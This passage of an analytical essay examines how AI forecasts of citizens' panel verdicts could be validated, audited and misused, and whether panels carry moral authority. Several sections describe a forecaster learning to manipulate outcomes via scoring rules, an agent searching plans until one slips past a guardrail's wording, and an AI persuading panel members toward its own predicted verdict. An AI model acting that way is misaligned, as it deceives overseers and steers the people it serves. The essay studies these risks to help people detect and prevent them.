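Local assemblies are not always much cheaper. New America's *Dollars for Democracy* (2025) reports $450,000 for one in Petaluma, California, that met on five weekends. The city of Fort Collins, Colorado, budgeted $150,000 for its own, but private money and volunteered staff time brought the total value closer to $500,000.

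The table prices four kinds of panel, using the OECD's average costs for juries and assemblies. It assumes that each panel answers 20 questions and that errors within a panel have a correlation of 0.3:

| Aim | Panels | Citizens' juries | Online polls | In-person polls | National assemblies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show that the AI's percentages beat the baseline by 4 points | 9 | €0.6m | $4.5m | $27m | €16m |
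| Error rate below 9.5%, with no errors | 10 | €0.7m | $5m | $30m | €18m |
| Error rate below 5%, with no errors | 20 | €1.3m | $10m | $60m | €36m |
| Error rate below 1%, with no errors | 100 | €6.7m | $50m | $300m | €182m |

One assembly costs as much as 27 juries. But a jury of 34 people misses the population's view by about 8 points through sampling alone, so no forecaster could expect to get many close questions all right, and comparing percentages would take more than nine juries. Asking a jury twenty questions is also ambitious, since the three-day juries in Manchester decided only ten. Many small panels are still probably a better use of a validation budget than a few large ones, because they allow for more briefings, speakers and topics. However, if those panels were all juries, the AI's forecasts for assemblies would remain untested.

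Probably no one will ever pay for enough panels to show that a forecaster's error rate is below 1%. A more plausible programme is ten to twenty online polls, costing perhaps $5 million to $10 million. These could show whether an AI clearly beats the baseline, but not whether it is nearly always right.

### Correcting many forecasts with a few panels

For some purposes a developer doesn't need to know whether each forecast is right. Suppose a company wants to know what share of a panel would approve of its chatbot's answers on sensitive subjects, on average. An AI can forecast the panel's approval for thousands of answers, but its forecasts may be consistently too high.

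Prediction-powered inference is a statistical method for this situation. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine many cheap predictions with a few real results. They first average the predictions over all the cases. They then measure how far the predictions missed in the cases with real results, and shift the average by that amount:

estimate = average forecast over all N cases + average of (real result − forecast) over the n audited cases

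Because the second term removes any consistent error, the estimate is right on average even if the AI is badly biased. The 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus

1.96 × √(variance of the errors / n + variance of the forecasts / N)

Suppose the AI forecasts approval for 2,000 answers, with an average of 64% and a standard deviation of 15 points. Organisers draw 50 of the answers and put each to a separate panel. On average, the panels' approval is 3 points lower than forecast, and the errors have a standard deviation of 8 points. The corrected estimate of average approval for all 2,000 answers is 61%, plus or minus 2.3 points. If the panels' approval figures have a standard deviation of 17 points, using the 50 panels alone would give a margin of 4.7 points, and it would take about 210 panels to reduce that to 2.3 points.

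If the company simply averaged the 2,000 forecasts, it would report 64% with a margin of only 0.7 points, and it would be wrong. Angelopoulos and colleagues tried this shortcut in every one of their applications, and each time the interval missed the true value. With the correction, they needed 189 labelled images instead of 449 to show that more than a fifth of galaxies have spiral arms. In the health insurance application, the correction reduced the number of records needed only from 6,653 to 5,569.

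*PPI++* (2023) points out that bad forecasts can make the original method less precise than ignoring the AI. Multiplying every forecast in the formula by a number λ (lambda) fixes this. The forecasts count fully when λ is 1 and not at all when it is 0. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) restates that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, and that a suitable λ makes it at least as precise as using the real panel results alone.

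Wei and Zhu (2026), in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, applied the method to 83 questions from two large American surveys, one on opinions and one on health. When the file of predictions is very large, n real results give about as much precision as n/(1 − R²) results would without predictions, where R² is the share of the variation that the predictions explain. An R² of 0.1 is equivalent to 11% more interviews, and an R² of 0.4 to 67% more. In the study, models trained on earlier survey data produced average gains of about 7% to 12%, while the best language models produced less than 3%.

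The R² of 0.78 in the chatbot example is very optimistic by that standard, but the tasks differ. Wei and Zhu predicted individual people's answers from facts such as age and education, whereas a panel forecaster predicts how approval varies from one question to the next, and an ordinary survey already reveals a good deal about that. To check whether the AI adds anything, a company could put the survey's results into the same formula in place of the AI's forecasts. If the interval came out nearly the same, the AI would be adding little.

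The guarantee holds only if the audited cases and the rest come from the same population, which a random draw ensures. The developer also must not have trained the AI on the panels that supply the correction, or the errors will look too small. Wei and Zhu warn that the intervals become unreliable when there are few independent sampling units. If the 50 audited answers had all gone to three panels, there would be only about three independent units, and the margin of 2.3 points would mean very little.

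Even when all the conditions hold, the guarantee covers the average, not any single answer. Suppose a forecast of 52% is corrected to 49%. If errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 8 points, the panel's real figure could easily lie between 33% and 65%. More panels would narrow the interval for the average but barely change this range, which reflects how far individual forecasts miss.

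Random audits can be used to estimate the risk of a large error on a single question if that question is also chosen at random. After 19 independent audits, the probability that the error on a twentieth random question exceeds all the previous ones is 1 in 20. But people usually want a forecast for a particular question, and something unusual about that question may make the AI fail.

### What a pass covers

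Suppose an AI passes a test on 20 online polls of British adults about chatbots, held in 2027 and 2028. The result supports relying on its forecasts for other questions from the same list, put to the same population under the same protocol at about the same time. Relying on them outside those conditions is extrapolation, and past panels show that each condition can matter.

The topic matters because opinion moves more on some topics than others. An AI that had learned from Meta's polls about chatbots to expect small changes would have done badly in Dallas. The population can matter too. Opinion on refugee numbers moved in Dallas but not in Pennsylvania six years later.

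Protocols differ in ways that are easy to overlook, such as when the final survey takes place. Norman Bradburn of NORC, who helped draft the questions for the 2023 American poll, told Democracy Journal that participants' policy views tend to revert once they get home. A forecaster validated against surveys from the event's last afternoon could therefore be quite wrong about what the same people would say six months later. Anyone who thinks the later opinion matters more would have to test the forecaster against later surveys instead.

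Audits also go out of date. If organisers hold one independent audit a month, and an event such as a scandal suddenly makes the AI wrong half the time, there is a one in eight chance that the next three audits find no error. A gradual decline is much harder to notice, because an AI whose error rate rises from 5% to 15% would make about two errors in the next 12 audits, which could easily be bad luck.

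Christiano's scheme partly addresses this because the continuing coin flips keep giving the AI new verdicts. But *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* warns that a system can perform very badly while adjusting to a change. Panels make this worse because each verdict takes months. Organisers could run cheap surveys on the audited questions between panels and hold extra panels when public opinion shifts sharply.

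### Rare questions with high stakes

Random audits measure ordinary performance well but are poor at finding rare failures. Suppose an AI faces 100,000 questions a year, of which 1,000 have high stakes, such as when an AI may report a user to the police. The AI could be wrong about all 1,000 and still be right 99% of the time overall, and 60 random audits would have a 55% chance of including none of them.

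Organisers can fix this by sampling the high-stakes questions more heavily and correcting for it afterwards. They might audit 40 ordinary questions and 20 high-stakes ones. Suppose the AI gets two of the 40 wrong (5%) and six of the 20 wrong (30%). Pooling the results gives eight errors in 60, or 13%, but this is too high because high-stakes questions make up a third of the audit and only 1% of all questions. Weighting each group by its share of all questions gives 0.99 × 5% + 0.01 × 30%, or about 5.3%.

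That overall figure is correct but unhelpful if rare mistakes cause most of the harm. If an error on a high-stakes question does 100 times as much harm as an ordinary one, the 1% of questions that are high-stakes account for about 86% of the expected harm. The usual formula for dividing up a sample would then assign about 41 of the 60 audits to them. Organisers should publish the error rate for each group as well as the weighted total.

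The formula needs the error rates, though, and nobody knows these before the first audits. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) treats the same problem for ordinary surveys, where a company has to divide a fixed budget for human answers among questions before any answers arrive. A model may capture well how people differ over paying $4 more for an oat-milk latte but give misleading answers about banning gas stoves, so the second question should get more of the budget. For panels, the simplest approach is to spread the first audits fairly evenly across kinds of question, then shift later ones towards the kinds where the AI did worst or where errors do the most harm.

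Oversampling has limits. After 20 correct forecasts out of 20 on high-stakes questions, the upper bound on the error rate is still about 14%. People also have to sort the questions into groups before the draw, and they may not recognise the dangerous ones. An audit can't improve the decision it checks, because the system has already acted on its forecast. If a question is rare and serious enough, it is better to hold a real panel every time and wait for the answer.

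### Deliberations that nobody can hold

People may want forecasts of verdicts that no organiser could produce, such as what the whole country would conclude after a year of study. Christiano considers a milder case, in which developers ask a predictor what a particular person would say after training as an overseer, without training anyone. They could do this if the predictor can handle more distant hypotheticals, but for safety's sake Christiano assumes that the consultation has to be a real possibility.

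Extrapolating to more people is easier than extrapolating to different conditions. If all of a country's citizens met in small groups with the same briefing, they would probably reach conclusions close to those of a few large random samples. But a real national deliberation would also include campaigns, advertising and party leaders telling their supporters what to think. A sealed weekend with 400 people has none of these, so larger panels of the same kind would not show their effect.

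Forecasting longer panels is harder because opinions may keep changing. Organisers could at least test whether an AI can extrapolate. They would give it results only from panels that met for one or two weekends, have it forecast the verdicts of panels that meet for four, and then hold some of those panels. If it did well, they could repeat the test with eight-weekend panels. Each success would make the AI's forecasts for the next length more believable.

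But this support differs from that of a random audit, where the error bounds hold because every question on the list had a known chance of selection. A deliberation that nobody can convene has no chance of selection. A developer could report that an AI's forecasts held up for deliberations of up to eight weekends, and state how many panels tested them, but no number of those panels would bound the AI's error for a year-long deliberation.

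## How could relying on the forecasts go wrong?

A random audit measures how well an AI forecasts panels that know nothing of its forecasts. Once people rely on the forecasts, they behave differently. Panel members may read the forecasts, companies may search for proposals that score well, organisers may use the AI to choose a briefing, and governments may stop paying for real panels. An AI that passed every test fairly could still mislead its users in any of these situations.

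### When the forecast changes the verdict

Publishing a forecast can change the verdict it predicts. Suppose a newspaper reports, a week before a panel meets, an AI forecast that 54% of the members will support a proposal. Some members may take this as a sign that sensible people support it, while others may resent having a machine predict their views. Campaigners can react too, perhaps by looking for a better speaker if they expect to lose. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction "performative" if it influences the outcome it aims to predict. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, gives election polls and traffic estimates as examples, since drivers can jam the route an app recommends.

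A simple model of this has two lines:

If nobody sees a forecast: v = u

If members see the forecast f: v = u + b(f − 50)

Here v is the panel's final support in per cent, u is what that support would have been without a forecast, and b measures how strongly members react to the predicted lead. Members follow the forecast if b is positive and go against it if b is negative.

Suppose u is 54 and b is 0.5. Publishing a forecast of 54% raises support to 56%, and publishing 56% raises it to 57%. The only forecast that comes true is the fixed point, where f equals v:

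f = 50 + (u − 50)/(1 − b) = 58

A developer who retrained the AI after each such panel would gradually arrive at 58%. Hardt shows that in models of this kind, retraining settles at the fixed point whenever b is between −1 and 1. If members defied the forecast very strongly, with b at −1.5, the forecasts would swing more widely each time, from 54% to 48%, then to 57%, then to 43.5%.

A forecast of 58% would match the result exactly, although only 54% of members would have supported the proposal without the forecast. A wrong forecast can also make itself partly true. If support would have been 48% without a forecast and the AI predicts 55%, support rises to 50.5%. An audit would then count the AI's prediction of a majority as correct, even though the forecast created that majority.

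Scoring can make this worse. The Brier score normally rewards forecasters for stating the probability they believe, but *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) shows that such rules generally stop rewarding honesty when forecasts influence outcomes. Suppose that publishing a probability p makes the chance of a yes vote 0.3 + 0.5p. The honest forecast is 60%, because publishing it makes the chance 60%, and its expected score is 0.24, where lower is better. Publishing 100% raises the chance of a yes to 80% and improves the expected score to 0.20. An AI trained to get the best score on panels that respond this way would learn to forecast yes with certainty, pushing them towards yes.

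For yes-or-no questions, Oesterheld and colleagues found scoring rules that bring the highest-scoring forecast as close as one likes to the fixed point, provided the forecast's influence is limited. They proved that this is impossible with three or more outcomes, such as when an assembly may adopt either of two voting systems or neither. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, constructs simple rules for yes-or-no questions that remove the incentive to manipulate.

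*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) points out that developers could accidentally end up with a manipulative forecaster if a model searches through possible forecasts for the one with the best expected score. The paper proposes making forecasters compete in a zero-sum game, so that they can't all gain by making the outcome easier to predict.

No experiment seems to have shown panel members a forecast of their own verdict, so nobody knows what b is. Organisers could estimate it by showing the forecast to a random half of the participants. Detecting a 5-point effect from the final answers alone would take about 1,570 people in each half, far more than most deliberative polls have. Hardt's equations suggest that a developer who knew b could bring the forecast back to 54% by applying the right penalty to large predicted leads, though hiding the forecast from the panel is simpler.

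### Scoring only the forecasts that nobody has read

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) builds this secrecy into the reward for an oracle, an AI that can act only by answering questions. In the paper's "counterfactual oracle", chance occasionally triggers an "erasure", and people never see the answer. An automatic system then waits for the outcome and scores the hidden answer against it. Otherwise, the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down before people read the answer. Since only unread answers can earn a reward, the oracle does best by predicting what will happen if nobody reads its answer.

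One experiment tested the idea on the profits of 26 fictional companies. If people saw the forecast, a company's profit was 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the forecast, so a company that would otherwise have made 6 made 7.8 after a public forecast of 6. A small neural network trained on cases where the forecast was erased before anyone saw it learned to predict those cases almost perfectly, but it kept making errors on the published forecasts.

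That is a serious drawback for an investor, who wants to know the actual profit. It matters much less for panels, because someone who wants to know what citizens would conclude for themselves wants the 54%, not the 58%. For other uses, people may even want a forecast to prove false. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) notes that a warning about a future risk ought to be self-negating. For example, a forecast that a panel would reject one clause of a bill is useful if it leads a ministry to rewrite the clause.

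The sealed forecasts in a random audit work much like erased answers, but the seal has to cover every forecaster. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against putting an erased question to a second oracle, and a commenter on *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* notes that several groups might run oracles independently. If three companies forecast the same panel's verdict and only one hides its answer, panel members can read the other two. The companies would need to use the same random draw to choose which questions to audit, and nobody could see a forecast on an audited question until the panel reported, perhaps months later.

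Scientist AI needs shielded panels for a related reason. If members read the forecast before they vote, their verdict is partly an effect of it. Scoring the predictor against that verdict would then break Bengio and colleagues' rule against rewarding a predictor for the effects of its answers. A sealed forecast can't sway the panel, so its error measures only how well the AI predicts. The shielding will still be incomplete if members have spent years reading the same AI's forecasts on similar questions.

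Developers can still use a panel that saw the forecast to learn how people react to forecasts. They can record in a later dataset that members read a forecast of 54% and ended at 56%.

For forecasts that people will see, Bengio and colleagues require the published number to remain the AI's prediction after it accounts for the effect of publishing that number. In the example, this gives 58%. Several numbers can meet this condition. In a bank-run example from Oesterheld and colleagues, a published probability of 10%, 60% or 90% would turn out to be accurate. Bengio and colleagues would have the surrounding software choose among such numbers by explicit, audited criteria. If a panel reacted like the bank's customers, choosing between 10% and 90% would largely mean choosing the verdict. Users can avoid this by asking what a panel that had seen no forecast would decide, because publishing the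 answer to that question doesn't change the correct answer.

### Searching for the wording with the best forecast

Suppose a chatbot company wants a rule that allows undisclosed help with personal messages. It generates 1,000 versions of the rule, has the AI forecast panel support for each, and campaigns for the version with the highest forecast. True support for the versions averages 55% with a standard deviation of 4 points. The forecasts are right on average, but their errors have a standard deviation of 8 points. If both follow bell curves and are independent, the search gives these results on average:

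| Versions searched | Forecast for the winning version | True support for it | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 55% | 0 points |
| 10 | 69% | 58% | 11 points |
| 100 | 77% | 59% | 18 points |
| 1,000 | 84% | 61% | 23 points |
| 10,000 | 89% | 62% | 28 points |

The search finds a somewhat more popular rule, but four-fifths of the winning version's apparent lead over the average is forecasting error. With 100 versions, the winner is forecast to clear the 75% threshold that the Dutch climate assembly used, but its true support is about 59%.

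An audit that draws from all 1,000 versions would almost certainly miss this, because the forecasts are unbiased across the whole set, so organisers have to audit the winners separately. One citizens' jury of 34 people would usually reveal a 23-point overstatement, and would cost about €67,000, going by the OECD's average figure.

A correction that takes less work is to keep only a fifth of the winner's lead and forecast 61% instead of 84%. This works if the AI's errors are random, but a search can also exploit systematic ones. If the AI overrates any rule that mentions "safeguards", nearly all the winning versions will mention them, and the correction will be too small. A second AI could check the winner, but only if it doesn't have the same weakness. The six simulated panels on South Korea's nuclear reactors all erred in the same direction.

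Even with perfect forecasts, the most popular wording may be the vaguest, such as a rule allowing "appropriate" help, which supporters and opponents can each read in their own way. Someone with no stake in the outcome could settle the wording before anyone runs a forecast, but the company could then no longer make honest improvements. At the least, the company should publish how many versions it tried.

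An AI agent working under a guardrail could run a similar search automatically, trying many plans until one passes. If panel forecasts had helped define what the guardrail counts as harm, the agent might find actions that the definition's wording allows but a real panel would reject. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a definition able to withstand such a search would "arguably already solve the alignment problem".

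Hewitt and colleagues compared changes of opinion after chatbot conversations with those in deliberative polls. They say they do not propose their benchmark as a target for optimising models, partly because a chatbot could produce the same changes in a quite different way. In Dallas, for example, support for baby bonds fell sharply after discussion. A chatbot trained to reproduce that fall might frighten users about government debt instead of helping them weigh the arguments. A chatbot may also sometimes have better information than the panel had, and training would then penalise it for being more helpful. Hewitt and colleagues recommend investigating large differences between the chatbot and poll results one by one, and say that differences which benefit the model's maker may deserve particular concern.

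### Whoever writes the briefing

Organisers decide which questions a panel considers, what it reads and whom it hears. If their choices favour one side, an AI trained on their panels will learn to predict verdicts that favour that side. The forecasts will match the verdicts, so an audit run by the same organisers will not reveal the bias.

Organisers can sway a verdict unintentionally through their choice of experts. The blog post *Citizens’ assemblies are open to manipulation* quotes Eoin O'Malley, who took part in Ireland's constitutional convention, as saying that "the choice of experts was highly significant". The experts all favoured keeping the Irish electoral system, so its flaws got less debate than O'Malley thought they should have. In an earlier experiment, O'Malley and colleagues found that members of a citizens' jury tended to follow experts who agreed with each other.

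An accurate forecaster would also make it easier for an organiser to steer a panel towards a particular verdict. Today the organiser has to guess which briefing will produce that verdict. With an AI that forecasts from the briefing, they could test 200 drafts in an afternoon, all fair enough to pass a review, and use the one with the most favourable forecast. Suppose the drafts' effects on the panel's support for the verdict have a standard deviation of 3 points. The organiser would gain about 3 points on average if the AI's errors had a standard deviation of 8 points, and about 8 points if its forecasts were perfect.

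A second team could expose the bias by writing its own briefing and holding its own panel on the same question, which roughly doubles the cost. Organisers could also let opposing sides supply the arguments, though somebody would still have to choose the sides. One commenter under the blog post suggests that a panel on Britain's membership of the European Union should get its information from the Remain and Leave campaigns. Another objects that many issues have more than two sides, and points to the National Issues Forums, an American programme whose briefings present three to five approaches. Organisers could also deny everyone access to the forecaster until the briefing is final, but that would prevent honest uses too, such as finding a passage that moves opinion suspiciously far.

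LawZero's guarantees do not cover this problem. Bengio and colleagues assume that nobody has chosen the training data to steer what happens after deployment, and they leave such attacks out of their analysis. They think this kind of selection would be difficult and very unlikely by accident. It seems more plausible with panels, because someone has to decide which panels to hold and what their members will read.

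### Members who ask an AI

Panel members can also get information that the organisers haven't approved. During an assembly that lasts for months, many will probably ask a chatbot about the subject at home, and this could affect their votes considerably.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had people rate a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discuss it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rate it again. The AI raised agreement by about 13 points compared with a chat on a neutral subject. Randomly chosen people raised it by 4.7 points. Elite debaters, including four world champions, raised it by 8.3, even though they had chosen the issues and spent about eight paid hours preparing. Of the people who opposed a proposal at first, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human.

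Suppose 60 members of a 150-person assembly oppose a recommendation, and 12 of them consult a chatbot instructed to argue for it. If the effect were the same, about six would change sides, twice as many votes as the Dutch recommendation on sharing goods needed to pass. The effect could well be smaller in an assembly, where members later hear the other side. Chatbots without instructions to persuade also seem to move people less. But recruiting more members can't average out the influence of one popular chatbot, since the new members may use it too.

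It would be worse still if members consulted the same AI that forecasts their panel's verdict. Even if organisers kept its forecast sealed, the AI could persuade members to reach the verdict it had predicted. Its accuracy would then partly measure its influence. To detect this, organisers could ask members which AI systems they had used and check whether forecasts were more accurate for panels whose members had used the forecasting model. Members who choose to use it may differ from the rest, so randomly assigning panels to use it or not would give more convincing evidence.

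Telling members that they are talking to an AI is unlikely to make it less persuasive. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that argued for a policy. The conversation raised support by 12.6 points without a label and 13.1 with a prominent "AI-generated" label. Nearly everyone already knew it was a chatbot. When people also saw its instructions, including the order to hide its aim, the shift fell to 6.3 points. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) tests a brief general warning before the conversation, which organisers could give to every member at almost no cost. Showing members the instructions is harder to arrange, because the chatbot's operator would have to reveal them truthfully.

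Organisers of a weekend poll could ask members to put their phones away. For a longer assembly, they could offer one shared assistant with published instructions and keep records of its conversations. They could also slow the assistant down. Hackenburg and colleagues found that when an AI had to write at human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. But those debaters were still persuasive, and a slow assistant would frustrate members who need help with translation or difficult documents.

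### When the real panels stop

A national assembly costs well over a million euros and a forecast costs almost nothing, so each time a forecast matches an assembly's verdict, the next assembly will look more like a waste of money. A government could gradually cut the assemblies without ever deciding to abolish them. The forecasts would look as authoritative as before, even though there would be fewer verdicts to check them against.

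Opinions would keep changing in the meantime. Hewitt and colleagues left immigration out of their benchmark because the relevant information had changed in the few years since the last poll. They expect many of the questions they included to need new polls soon, too. Suppose considered opinion drifts unpredictably by about 4 points a year, and an AI's errors have a standard deviation of 8 points when its data are fresh. After four years without new panels, the standard deviation would be about 11 points. Ordinary surveys would reveal some of the drift, but they wouldn't show whether people had begun to respond differently to the arguments.

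The AI's training data could also fill up with its own forecasts. If newspapers report a forecast as "what informed citizens think", a later model may treat the report as evidence of a verdict. Hardt analyses repeated training on mixtures of real and model-generated data. In a simple version, a share m of the records on a question repeat the previous forecast and the rest are real verdicts:

next forecast = (1 − m) × true verdict + m × previous forecast

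Each round of training multiplies the old error by m, the share of records that aren't real. If half the records are real, a 10-point error falls below 1 point after four rounds. If a tenth are real, it takes 22 rounds, and if none are, the error never shrinks. LawZero's format should help because it would record a newspaper's statement as a claim that someone made, but it can't supply the missing verdicts.

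A partial decline can be just as harmful if forecasts determine which panels are still held. A ministry might save money by holding panels only on proposals with a forecast chance of approval above 50%. It would then find some proposals that were wrongly forecast to pass, but none that were wrongly forecast to fail. The random draw therefore has to include proposals that are forecast to fail, even though paying for those panels will seem especially wasteful.

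A fee on the forecasts could protect the panels by funding them. Ten citizens' juries a year would cost about €670,000, or 67 cents for each of a million forecasts. Governments could also make the right to use a forecaster expire unless the forecaster has passed a minimum number of recent audits. Organisers would then have to keep recruiters and moderators available even in years when the AI seemed to be doing well. A cancelled panel could also leave officials without forecasts for several months.

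## Does a panel's verdict, or a forecast of it, carry moral authority?

Suppose organisers solve all these problems, so that briefings are fair, forecasts stay sealed, and the AI predicts nearly every verdict correctly. It now forecasts that 58% of a British panel would let chatbots help with personal messages without telling the recipient. Anyone who acts on this forecast assumes that a real panel's verdict would show what is right, or at least legitimate, and that a prediction of the verdict can do the same when no panel has met.

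Whether a decision is right and whether it is legitimate are separate questions. A jury that convicts an innocent person after a fair trial gets the answer wrong, but the judge is still entitled to pass sentence. A vigilante may punish the real culprit without having any authority to do so. Some defenders of panels argue that panels tend to find good answers, and others argue that a fair procedure gives everyone else a reason to accept the result.

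### Do panels tend to be right?

The political theorist Hélène Landemore argues that a randomly selected group can outperform a small group of experts because its members think about problems in more varied ways. Ten health economists might all overlook a flaw in a hospital staffing plan that a cleaner who has worked night shifts might notice. Discussion lets people pool what they know, and a majority vote then cancels out some of their remaining mistakes.

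The argument about voting rests on the jury theorem, which the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose an odd number of people, n, vote on a question with two possible answers, one of which is correct. Each person votes correctly with probability p, independently of the others. The probability that the majority is correct is

P = Σ C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k from (n + 1)/2 to n

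Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k people out of n. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Marquis de Condorcet’s Jury Theorem and Democracy* (2022) explains how to add up the possibilities. If three jurors are each right 60% of the time, the chance that all three are right is 0.6³ = 0.216 and the chance that exactly two are is 3 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.432, so the majority is right 64.8% of the time. With 101 jurors, it is right about 98% of the time. But if each juror is right 40% of the time, a majority of 101 is right only about 2% of the time, so a large group can be much worse than one person.

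Real jurors influence one another, as 1000-Word Philosophy notes, so their votes are not independent. Even if they never spoke, they would share the same evidence. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, give the example of wind blowing an innocent person's hair to a crime scene. Adding jurors wouldn't correct the error this evidence can cause, because they would all see the same hair.

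Let q be the probability that the evidence points to the truth, and M the probability that the majority interprets the evidence as an ideal observer would. In a simple version of their model, the majority is right with probability

q × M + (1 − q) × (1 − M)

The second term covers the cases where the jury misreads misleading evidence and is right by luck. Condorcet's formula gives M, which approaches 1 as the jury grows, so the whole expression approaches q. The table assumes that each juror interprets the evidence correctly 60% of the time:

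| Jurors | Right if the evidence never misleads | Right if it misleads one time in five |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 56% |
| 3 | 65% | 59% |
| 101 | 98% | 79% |
| Limit for very large juries | 100% | 80% |

Members of a panel share the same evidence, which comes from its briefing and speakers. If that evidence is misleading on a fifth of questions, the panel would not answer more than 80% correctly even if it included the whole country.

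Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) conclude, more encouragingly, that large crowds are "fallible but better than small groups". They assume that people's votes are independent once everything that influences all of them, such as shared evidence, is held fixed. They also assume that easy questions are at least as common as correspondingly hard ones, so that, for example, questions each person has a 70% chance of getting right are at least as common as those with a 30% chance. Discussion helps in this model because it can make people better at judging the question.

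Nobody knows whether easy questions are that common in ethics. Dietrich and Spiekermann, in *Jury Theorems*, point out that people who discover that they are usually wrong can improve by reversing their answers. But they can discover this only if somebody can check their answers. Nobody can do that for moral questions, so a panel could be wrong about animals 70% of the time without ever finding out.

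The jury theorem also assumes that there is a correct answer. Dietrich and Spiekermann use Britain's 2016 referendum on the European Union to show that whether there is one can depend on the question's wording. Whether voters "prefer" to remain is a question about their wishes, while whether membership is "better for the UK" seems to be a question of fact. The referendum question was what the UK "should" do, and philosophers disagree about which kind of question that is. Someone who thinks there are no moral facts could still apply the theorem to the factual parts of a dispute, such as whether a disclosure rule would reduce fraud.

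The philosopher David Estlund adds an objection about how organisers divide up the options. When people choose between one very specific proposal and everything else, they may have less than a 50% chance of recognising that the specific proposal is best, even if they would do well choosing between two broad options. Dietrich and Spiekermann think this matters only when one option is much more specific than the other. That is often true of votes on an assembly's recommendations. For example, the Dutch climate assembly voted on whether to put all ministers in one building, and the alternative was every other way of organising a government.

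### Does a fair procedure create an obligation?

Estlund thinks democratic decisions can have authority even when they are wrong. On his view, which he calls epistemic proceduralism, a law gets its authority from a procedure that does better than chance at finding right answers and is acceptable from every reasonable point of view. This explains why we obey a fair court that has made a mistake. Estlund also warns that expertise doesn't give someone authority over others. For example, my neighbour may know how I should spend my money without being entitled to spend it.

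The philosopher Jürgen Habermas argued that a rule is valid only if everyone it affects could agree to it in a free and reasoned discussion. Panels come closer to such a discussion than most political debate, since members have to listen to opponents and the organisers try to stop anyone from dominating. But if 58% of a 400-person panel supports a rule, that still falls far short of agreement by everyone affected.

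Fishkin makes a weaker claim, that the results of deliberative polls have "recommending force" because they represent what the public would think under good conditions. A government that ignores them owes people an explanation, but neither it nor anyone else is obliged to follow them. This is the easiest of the three positions to defend, and it fits how governments usually treat panels, as with the Dutch cabinet's promise of a reasoned reply.

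### Lafont's objection

The philosopher Cristina Lafont has made one of the most influential cases against letting panels make binding decisions. Random selection makes a panel representative of the public, and deliberation then turns its members' hasty opinions into considered ones. In *Can Democracy be Deliberative & Participatory?*, Lafont (2017) argues that because of this change, the members no longer think like the rest of the public by the end of the weekend, so they cannot claim to speak for it.

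This leaves defenders of panels with an awkward choice. If panels should decide because they make good decisions, there is no reason to insist that they mirror the public, and organisers should add foreigners or exclude biased citizens whenever this would improve the result. It would also be hard to explain why uninformed voters should keep choosing governments. If panels should decide because their members resemble the public, that resemblance is weakest precisely when deliberation makes a difference.

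Panel members also disagree with one another. Lafont points out that someone who trusts Oxfam's advice on poverty can't also trust the opposite advice from the Chamber of Commerce. Similarly, a citizen can't sensibly trust a panel's majority before knowing which side it took. Requiring everyone to obey it anyway would demand "blind deference". In *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts*, Lafont compares the idea that panel members represent people by being like them with the populist idea of a leader who embodies the people.

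One reply is that deference need not be blind. Passengers on a sinking ship follow the captain because they understand why someone has to coordinate the evacuation, and citizens can likewise look at why a panel changed its mind. In Fishkin's example, a 2011 deliberative poll in Japan, support for moving to individual pension funds fell from 69% to 29% when participants realised that they would carry the investment risk themselves. Anybody can judge whether that is a good reason. Lafont answers that citizens who check the reasons are trusting themselves rather than the panel. This seems correct, but it only counts against binding panels, because a panel that gets people to examine a good argument has done something useful even if nobody defers to it.

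Fishkin also replies that a government has to take some view of what the public wants. An ordinary poll leaves out almost everyone too, and it records what people think before they have studied the question. This is a good reason for a minister to prefer the deliberative poll, but it doesn't give the participants in either poll a right to decide.

A third reply uses the size of the shift. In Dallas, support for baby bonds fell from 43% to 13%, so at least 30 of every 43 initial supporters must have dropped their support. A supporter at home can infer that they would probably have done so too. In London, support for voting at 16 rose from 40% to 51%, so at least 11 of every 60 people who had not supported it must have changed their minds. That tells someone at home who disagreed at the start much less about what they would have concluded. Organisers could make such comparisons more useful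 by publishing what share of people with each starting opinion changed it. Even then, someone could know that they would probably have been persuaded without actually being persuaded.

Lafont does support other uses of panels, such as starting a public debate rather than ending it. If a minority can show that most members of a representative panel came to share its view, it has strong evidence with which to challenge the existing majority.

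### People and animals with no seat

Even a perfect sample of citizens leaves out many of those a decision affects. The Dutch climate assembly discussed what people eat, which affects farm animals, people in other countries at risk of flooding and people who will be born in 2080, none of whom could be members.

O'Flynn and Sood, in *What Would Dahl Say?*, assess panels by the standards of the political scientist Robert Dahl, who thought that a democracy should include all adults who have to live under its decisions. This standard is hard to apply. For example, a deliberative poll on schools in Northern Ireland admitted only parents of school-aged children, which left out people who would have children later and would live with the reforms for longer than current parents. Dahl's standard also doesn't cover foreigners whom a decision may harm but who aren't subject to it.

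Some citizens have no chance of being selected. O'Flynn and Sood note that telephone sampling often misses prisoners, homeless people and hospital patients. Across 14 deliberative polls, about three-quarters of the people invited did not take part. O'Flynn and Sood quote John Stuart Mill's warning that the interest of the excluded "is always in danger of being overlooked", even when those in power mean no harm.

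Organisers can hold panels in other countries, as Meta did, and see whether the verdicts agree. They can appoint advocates for future people and animals, but nobody can ask those groups whether their advocates represented them well. The advocates also have no vote, so the panel's members still decide how much the suffering of pigs counts.

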